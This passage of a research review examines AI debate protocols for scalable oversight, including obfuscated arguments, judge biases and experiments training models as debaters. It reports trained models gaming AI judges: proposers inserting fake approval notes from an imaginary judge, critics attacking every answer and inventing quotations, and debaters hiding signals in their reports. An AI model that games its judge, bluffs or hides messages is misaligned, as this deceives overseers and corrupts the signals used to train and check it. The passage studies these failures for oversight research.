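where η is a margin of error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. If stability fails, the protocol may therefore reject correct answers, but it won't start to reward false ones. A developer who isn't sure that stable arguments exist can use it without losing this protection.

Together, the two guarantees let the developer check on training. In the example with ρ = 1.5 and one split, a fully honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 4/9, or about 0.44. A prover that averages 0.40 against a good estimator must be answering correctly at least 90% of the time, apart from the small error term. But against a poor estimator, a prover could earn the same amount by exploiting the estimator's mistakes.

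The theorem shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but not how to find one in practice. The proof constructs it by playing the prover against itself and repeatedly correcting the estimator wherever the prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Each correction needs the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on hard questions, and training would have to find an estimator another way. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator keeps up with the prover's current strategy. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a prover can still lie successfully on some of them.

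Li and colleagues removed several of these limitations in October 2026. In their protocol, the opponent picks sub-claims at random instead of estimating probabilities. It can first object that the argument is too fragile, and the prover loses at once if the argument's ρ is over the limit. With a limit of 1.5, a prover defending the program with three essential functions loses immediately, even if the program has no bugs. Another argument might rest on three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough, with the prover claiming that all three hold. If the conclusion is false, at least two of the pieces are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least two times in three. This guarantee holds for each question separately, but the protocol covers the same class of arguments as before.

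Protocols that don't use debate can have the same restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. Their protocols question a single model, but those that treat human judgment as an arbitrary black box work only for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, return one model to a saved state between questions, much as cross-examination does, and also need robustness. In a test with an image classifier as the judge, their checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even for computations that called it 67 million times. This saving depends on robustness, because if one wrong human answer can change the result, a checker that reads only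 a few answers will probably miss it.

### Has the protocol solved the problem?

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving on the AI Alignment Forum. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with the comment. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but the researchers say in it that they "mitigate" the problem.

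Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at UK AISI, questioned Barnes's assessment. He argued that if people had thought obfuscated arguments would let false claims win, a proof that they need not do so should be significant news. Barnes answered that the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid accepting false claims by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject many true claims.

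Barnes wants a protocol that accepts the proof of a primality test, where a good mathematician could quickly find any wrong step, but rejects the claim that a huge number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges, where nobody could quickly find a false part. Stability doesn't distinguish these arguments, because both depend on every part being true.

Barnes also thought the problem might be smaller than it looks, because debaters may usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Nobody has measured how often such arguments exist. Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a valid but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence of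 a proof's naturalness would look like. Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and hoped to build data sets to test for it directly.

The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both have the same knowledge, which is reasonable if they are copies of one model and the estimator can see the prover's context or reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments the estimator can't defend against. This limits the protocol to cases where the developer has an equally capable model to act as the estimator.

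I think Barnes is right that the protocol leaves the original problem open.

The advance is narrower. It gives developers a measurable property, stability, for identifying which arguments they can safely reward, and it shows that an honest opponent doesn't need vastly more computing power than a dishonest prover.

### Training models to play it

Everything so far concerns ideal players. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of the protocol and found that the models learned almost nothing. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover argued that a particular answer was correct and split this claim into sub-claims. The estimator gave each sub-claim a probability, and the prover chose which to pursue. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, judging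 the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

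The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and by one measure, training barely changed the prover from the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed similar results, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In one debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

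Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The rules may make honesty the best strategy, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find it. They argue that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes, and their models are far weaker than current ones. They write in their summary that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

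The trial does show that the protocol depends on the prover and estimator having skills that its rules can't give them. If the prover can't write relevant sub-claims, the estimator has nothing sensible to assess, and its poor probabilities then make the prover's reward noisy. Guan and Hou suggest first making the final verdicts reliable, then checking the quality of the sub-claims, then training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training it together with the prover. They would test for obfuscation last.

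UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch shows where such a protocol would fit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
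3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A debate protocol mainly has to support the second claim. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate have the right form, since under them a prover near the best strategy answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. Because they allow some false answers, they also depend on the fourth claim, and would offer little assurance where a single lie could cause a disaster. The first claim did not hold for Guan and Hou's models, so their results provide little evidence about the second.

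### Accurate reports that carry other information

A debater that satisfies all four claims can still serve a hidden aim by choosing among winning strategies, as in the unsafe-bridge example from Holland and colleagues.

In another of their examples, the task is to find any marked entry in a long list. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the hidden fact is which half. A debater that searches at random and reports the first marked entry it finds is always correct, but someone who sees only that answer can guess the hidden fact correctly 75% of the time. A debater that can choose where to search first can also use its choices to send a message of its own. The opponent can't challenge this unless the rules fix the order of the search, because the reported answer is still correct.

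Doubly-efficient debate is especially vulnerable to a debater sending signals by slightly changing the probabilities it reports. It defends against obfuscation by having the debater write everything out, which also gives the debater more places to hide a signal.

Holland and colleagues' consistency check lets the opponent challenge a steady drift over several reports. It works because honest errors are about as likely to be too high as too low, so they mostly cancel out over many reports, while a steady push in one direction does not. The average of 100 honest reports typically has about a tenth of the error of a single report. When K is 1, the judge can therefore use a limit of about 0.00017 for the average, instead of 0.0017 for a single report, without penalising an honest debater for ordinary sampling error.

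They consider penalising inaccurate reports, but a debater might value its hidden aim more than the penalty. They also mention limiting who can read the transcript, shortening debates and changing how precisely debaters report probabilities, but warn that each could affect whether the right side wins. For example, if debaters rounded every report to the nearest 0.01, they could no longer send signals through tiny adjustments. But rounding introduces errors of up to 0.005, about three times what the judge allows, so honest debaters would lose challenges.

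A more thorough remedy would be a debate that reveals only the verdict. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to such debates, where the claims depend on black-box judgments and the honest opponent has limited computing power. The result concerns a debater that wants to hide its evidence from an opponent and a judge who may cooperate. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness because the prover decides how to split each claim, and information hidden in the sub-claims is listed among its unsolved problems.

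## How the biases of human judges shift verdicts

The protocols designed to counter obfuscated arguments end with a person judging one small claim, and they treat that verdict as the truth. If people reliably misjudge such claims, a dishonest debater can win even when the protocol works as intended.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors favour neither side, so they weaken the reward for honesty without reversing it. Suppose a judge always picks the honest side in the 60% of debates they can follow and guesses at random in the other 40%. The honest debater then wins 80% of debates, so training still favours honesty, though learning takes more debates. If five such judges make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

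A systematic error can reverse the reward, because a debater can learn to cause it. Let h be the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the honest side when nobody exploits the error, and let b be the number of percentage points by which exploiting it moves verdicts. If only the dishonest debater exploits it, the honest debater wins h − b per cent of debates. Dishonesty becomes the better strategy when

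b > h − 50.

The average shift that Liu and colleagues measured in their study of cognitive biases, 8.6 points, gives a sense of scale:

| Honest side wins without the tactic | Honest side wins against an 8.6-point tactic |
|---|---|
| 55% | 46.4% |
| 58.6% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 56.4% |
| 90% | 81.4% |

Subtraction is only an approximation, because the same tactic probably changes fewer verdicts when one side is already far ahead. But it shows why OpenAI's 90% target was sensible. If each judge picks the honest side less than half the time, adding judges makes a majority vote for that side less likely. Five judges who each pick the honest side 46.4% of the time will do so by majority vote only 43% of the time.

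An honest debater can copy some tactics, such as using more words or more technical language. If both sides do this, the effects may cancel out, but the judge reads a worse debate. Other tactics depend on bad reasoning, and a debater who copies those is no longer honest.

When judges are less accurate on harder questions, the drop alone doesn't show its cause. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that judges may simply struggle more, or true arguments may have lost their advantage over false ones, so that debaters increasingly argue for whatever convinces the judge. To help distinguish these causes, they built five data sets of worked solutions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Researchers can use them to check whether a winning debater found a real flaw.

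In recursive debates, the debaters also influence which questions reach the judge. As Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), repeating a question enough times can correct for random noise, but avoiding a systematic error requires a different question. Even if people misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer most debates toward those questions.

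Irving's partial remedy lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human answers to a small share ε of questions. The system saves a copy of the attacker at the start, and that copy decides which answers to overrule. Before the debate continues, the protocol tests the copy on random questions to check that it overrules no more than ε of the answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can then win only with an argument that still holds when any ε share of the answers is wrong.

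The quota has to be a share of some set of questions, and Irving doesn't settle which one. A reader pointed out that if the set is very broad, the few questions that matter to a debate may all fit within the quota, so the attacker could overrule them all. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it slightly. That would find the largest quota that still allows progress, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

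### Studying the judge

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments can show whether people judge debates well enough. They described debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias, the debates could end up unbiased, whereas a judge who happily accepts whatever confirms the bias would reward debaters for reinforcing it. This led to their intuition that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they didn't know whether people are above it.

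They proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, as the OpenAI trials did, and asking whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. The question concerns the winning strategy because debaters picked at random may lie badly. They also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another and whether training improves it. They hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently predict world events better than many professionals.

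Irving and Askell suggested testing whether debate can correct a known bias. In an earlier study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned names, and whether the name sounded white or African American significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell wondered whether a few steps of debate would help, since judges might see an argument against an applicant based on a name as openly racist.

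The researchers' own informal trials showed that a judge can be consistently wrong for simpler reasons. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected an easy mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the biases of human judges matter for AI safety research itself. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. AI agents doing the research could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending any sabotage.

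### Detective stories with known culprits

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can gain votes by exploiting a bias. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and trophy. One AI debater accused the real culprit, while the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the mystery had tended to suspect that person.

Each side described the scene, made its case and gave one rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story differently but couldn't invent new ones. The judges saw the debate but not the story.

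Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a single tactic (four tactics, two sides and two versions of each combination), for a total of 68 debates. The table shows what each tactic involved and how far it moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Estimated shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later reasoning around the facts it had opened with | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
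| Fallacies | Relied repeatedly on one flawed pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or other professional-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and an additional supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The study recruited 400 people online and offered a 50-cent bonus for identifying the side that accused the culprit. Excluding people who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about left 369 judges. Each judge read one debate, which was manipulated for 297 of them and plain for the other 72.

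Across all four tactics, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising with only 72 to 76 judges for each. The study is therefore evidence that the tactics work as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular one works or that verbosity is the most effective.

### What the 8.6 points measure

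Side A spoke first in every debate. Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time when it used a tactic and 49.7% of the time when side B used one. The reported shift is half of this 17.2-point difference, on the assumption that a tactic helps both speakers about equally.

The plain debates give some reason to doubt this assumption. Judges chose side A in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when side A used a tactic. Only side B won more often when it used a tactic, with its share of verdicts rising from 29.2% to 50.3%. The plain debates had only 72 judges, so side A's true share in them could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%, and the uneven effect may be due to chance. Still, the data give little reason to think that the tactics helped side A, which spoke first.

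The honest side had almost no advantage in the plain debates, where judges picked the real culprit in 37 of 72, or 51%. The published figures imply that they did so about 60% of the time when the true side used a tactic, and about 43% when the false side did. In this setting, a debater who used these tactics to defend a false answer would win more often than an honest opponent who didn't. But the honest side's advantage was so small that even a two-point bias would have reversed it. Accuracy may have been low because the innocent suspects were the ones who had already fooled readers.

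Liu and colleagues also used six AI models as judges to screen each manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the side using the tactic and none switched away; otherwise they generated it again. The result therefore probably overestimates the usual effect of such rhetoric.

The measured effect could underestimate what a trained debater would achieve, because training also selects for tactics that move the judge, over many more attempts than the study did. But the study can't show this, because its debaters were told to use the tactics. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether models would learn to exploit judges during training.

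Another limitation is that when one side used a tactic, the other side's speeches stayed the same as in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never pointed out that an argument was padded or that a choice between two options was false. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about his experiments, Julian Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would encourage manipulation. He answered that the other debater has to point it out, and that judges can refuse to accept arguments made in bad faith. The detective study tested neither safeguard, so an opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect.

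The tactics also involved more than style, since the verbose debater gave an extra reason that might sensibly persuade a judge.

Finally, there were only four stories, all of them fiction. The 95% interval reflects differences between judges, not how much the effect might vary between stories. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects may be different in scientific debates. In a mystery, several suspects are plausible by design, and a layperson can follow everything that is said. Jargon could be more impressive or more annoying in a technical debate, which a layperson can't fully follow.

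### Speaking order, awareness and physical evidence

The largest difference in the study came from speaking order, not from the four tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The apparently strong advantage for the first speaker may come from differences between the stories. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always spoke second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Liu and colleagues say this balance lets them estimate the effect of order without confounding, but four stories are too few for that. If people found the briefcase and trophy stories harder, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

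The AI models used for screening showed the opposite pattern. On the plain debates, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This is weak evidence against the idea that the second pair of stories was harder, although what is hard for models may not be hard for people. Running every debate in both orders would settle the matter. Carro and colleagues did not have debaters take turns in their study because earlier evidence suggested that the second speaker has an advantage.

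Few judges recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using a tactic, and 11% also identified the tactic. Many of those who named only the side may have been guessing, since judges reported noticing bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of those without manipulation.

Judges who correctly identified the side using the tactic had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Awareness may have protected them, but they were asked after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be readier to call it biased. They also found the culprit about as often as the other judges did (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the true side used the tactic in about half of the debates, so judges who distrust a manipulative speaker will sometimes reject the truth. Being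 familiar with the bias didn't help either.

The researchers also asked judges to explain their verdicts, and 242 gave usable answers. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. It would be tempting to conclude that judges should concentrate on physical evidence, but a breakdown by story suggests otherwise:

| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Relied on something else |
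|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 correct (63%) | 31 of 41 correct (76%) |
| Necklace | 29 of 34 correct (85%) | 4 of 16 correct (25%) |
| Briefcase and trophy | 2 of 3 correct | 51 of 129 correct (40%) |

Judges who cited physical evidence did better overall, but nearly all of them had read one of the two stories that people found easier. Their advantage comes almost entirely from the necklace story, where the decisive clue was the marks that the thief's heels had left in the carpet. Many judges of that story instead suspected a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others. Physical evidence helps when it solves the case, but a judge doesn't know in advance whether it will.

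It didn't protect judges from the tactics, either. Judges who relied on it sided with the manipulative debater in 31 of 45 debates (69%), slightly above the 62% average.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The detective study used unfamiliar stories, so its judges had no reason to favour either suspect beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. The judges assessed factual claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions they questioned two AI debaters, and in others a single consultant who argued for the right answer half the time.

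| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures compare the final results of debate with those of consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, apparently because consultants misled them so often. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates.

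The study is encouraging, but it is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it seems. Before any debate, the sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, so their general views can't have misled them much about these claims. For example, a sceptic could easily judge correctly the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, and someone who believes in masks could get it wrong. The study by Carro and colleagues, where judges started at 41.3% accuracy, is better evidence that debate can help people whose beliefs favour the wrong answer.

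Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate changed the minds of 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. A dishonest debater should therefore do best when arguing for falsehoods the judge already firmly believes, as Irving and his co-authors feared when they first proposed debate.

These results are consistent with the detective study, because Rahman and colleagues measured how much ordinary debate helps, while Liu and colleagues measured how much a manipulative debater can gain. The debaters in the Rahman study were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and they had not been trained to beat these judges or told what the judges believed. They argued mostly by citing conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. If a manipulative tactic lowered the honest side's win rate by 8.6 points in every setting, honest debaters would still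 win 61.5% of the COVID-19 debates. They would win 49.0% in the study by Carro and colleagues, where judges reached 57.6% accuracy with debate.

Judges may also have prior beliefs about the AI system itself. People who know that a model is usually right may accept its answer without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, researched it online, and became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Half of them also received advice from the model on what to look up, but this brought no overall improvement.

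In a preliminary study with 192 other participants, people who could chat with an older model answered 69% of questions correctly, while the model alone got 75%. Showing people a short argument for each answer raised their score to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's. So people in these experiments added little or no accuracy to the answers they were supposed to check. Neither experiment included a multi-round debate.

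When two copies of one model defend opposite answers, trust in the model gives the judge no reason to prefer either. But if one model proposes an answer and a critic attacks it, the judge knows which answer the system offered. A judge who expects the system to be right may then dismiss a valid criticism, and the proposer would benefit from that trust without using any tactic.

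## What AI debaters learn when trained against an AI judge

The debaters in the studies of human judges were not trained to beat those judges. When the judge's verdict is the reward, reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever sways the verdict, which may be a sound argument, bluster or an invented quotation. The model can learn such a tactic without anyone having thought of it first. Rules that work with untrained debaters can therefore fail once training starts.

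Training takes thousands of verdicts, so researchers usually use a weaker AI model as the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter model to debate short stories that the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. When they trained a consultant instead, accuracy did not improve. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

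Refutation seemed to matter little, though. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time with two one-sided cases written without seeing the other side's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater a side, so their experiment can't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers. Two teams tested that in 2026 by letting a proposer write its own solutions to mathematics problems.

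### Three measures

Both teams knew the right answers but kept them from the judge, so they could track three things during training:

- **Answer accuracy** is the share of problems for which the proposer's final answer is right.
- **Reward** is the score that the judge's verdicts give the proposer.
- **Agreement** is how well the verdicts match the truth.

If reward rises while accuracy falls, the proposer is learning to please the judge instead of solving the problems.

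The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts that are right, but this can mislead. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of all solutions without reading them. It will be right 70% of the time, though its verdicts carry no information. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

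The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for the judge that doesn't read, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

The numerator of the MCC is proportional to a − b, where a is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. The MCC is therefore positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of the correct solutions than of the wrong ones.

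### Critics who attack everything

In July 2026, a small research team reported training Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, as both proposer and critic on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others. The team used a proposer and a critic instead of two rival proposers because two debaters who choose their own answers often offer the same solution and then argue about trivial details.

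In the short version, the critic responded to the proposal and then the judge decided. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. For comparison, the team trained one model on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the true answers. They expected the first to do worst and the second to do best.

Answer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between the two comparison runs, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, all four runs did about equally well. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

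In the long version with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. It also learned to agree in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly with the stronger judge.

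The team blamed the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the proposal and also give it the last word. The critic therefore has no reason to admit that a proposal is right. They suggested penalizing spurious critiques or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

These results come from one random seed, and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the run without a critic. The higher accuracy with debate is therefore only weak evidence that debate helps. The evidence about the critics' behaviour is stronger, because that behaviour appeared with both judges and follows directly from what the rules reward.

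### How a wrong verdict can train better answers

The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse because training depends on differences between rewards. The Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the group's average. If a critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change.

Suppose six of the eight solutions are correct. The numbers below are invented, but they show what a harsh critic might do:

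| | Before the critic turns harsh | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct solutions | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 40% | 10% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 82.5% | 45% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Correct solution's reward, compared with the average | +0.125 | +0.05 |
| Wrong solution's reward, compared with the average | −0.375 | −0.15 |

Afterwards, the judge is wrong more often than right, but correct solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. Training therefore still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, though with only 40% of the original force. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, also argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

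Training a proposer on the judge's verdicts can fail in two ways. A harsh critic weakens the training signal, and if it wins every debate, all solutions earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing. Training can also reward the wrong solutions. If the judge accepts one kind of wrong solution more often than correct ones, training will favour that kind, even if the judge rejects most other wrong solutions and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is positive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar distinction between accepting a wrong answer, which teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, and rejecting a right one, which only withholds a reward.

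Wrong rejections matter more if the developer also wants to use debates after training to check individual answers, because a judge that rejects most correct answers is of little use for that.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind's study, published in August 2026, tested whether an opponent stops the proposer from finding such tricks. The researchers trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They didn't train the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

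One model again played both proposer and critic, and each player could reason privately before writing its public statement. In the main experiment, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, and the judge decided. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate, and the proposer's reward was the share in its favour. If six of the eight favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

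| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training without an opponent and training on the true answers, or about 45%. This percentage is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run, and because the researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they warn overstates their confidence.

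The results after the peak matter more, because on a task with no answer key a developer can't see the peak and so can't stop training there. Without an opponent, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge's MCC held up for much longer.

The unopposed proposer's most common trick was to write comments in its solution that posed as approval from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

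In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set of leftover letters gives 704. The proposer counted only the ways the first seven letters could be left or typed, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, because it assumed that letter 9 is always still to come and goes first. Its solution included notes in which an imaginary critic "can't find flaws" and an imaginary judge finds the logic clean, and the real judge accepted 128.

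Tricks like this carry over easily from one problem to another. The researchers found that the judge's rewards differed much less between training problems and new problems than rewards based on true answers did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same whatever the problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn to use a trick everywhere even if it works on only a few training problems.

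When the proposer faced a critic, it stopped impersonating the judge, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a variable could reach the edge of its range. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root at that edge. The judge agreed and rejected the answer.

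The critic was less scrupulous when the proposer was right. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it sometimes complained about ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had prompted it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it ended up behaving the same way as a critic told to attack, because the reward influenced its behavior more than the instruction did.

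Rewards could also override bad instructions. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. During training, it soon learned to ignore these instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as usual. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned a hidden aim in earlier training might not give it up so easily.

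### What the word limits cost

Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. All three limits prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers conclude that, with current models, training on debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

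The drawback of word limits is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The limits didn't visibly hurt here, since peak accuracy was similar at all three lengths, but an error in a competition problem often comes down to one bad step. A flaw in a large program or a legal argument may take much longer to explain, and the judge would then miss errors that the critic had found.

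The blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, because users need only the proposer's first answer after training. It compares the critic to a defence attorney who may lie and who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The researchers were disappointed, however, by the quality of the arguments, which included capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

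This defence leaves out one reason the researchers want accurate rewards, which is that a model often rewarded for cheating in training may become more willing to cheat in general. In both experiments, the same model plays both roles, so it learns to bluff as the critic while it learns to solve problems as the proposer. It might learn to bluff only as the critic, but neither team tested whether the habit spreads. Using separate models would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

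### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In experiments with a weakened judge, the DeepMind researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic soon relied mostly on bold bluffs. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic.

The right of reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable, and it also brought the proposer's accuracy close to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer answered that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the right solution. The proposer learned to use capital letters and accusations as well, so the debates did not become more honest in tone. The reply did not help with the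 ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

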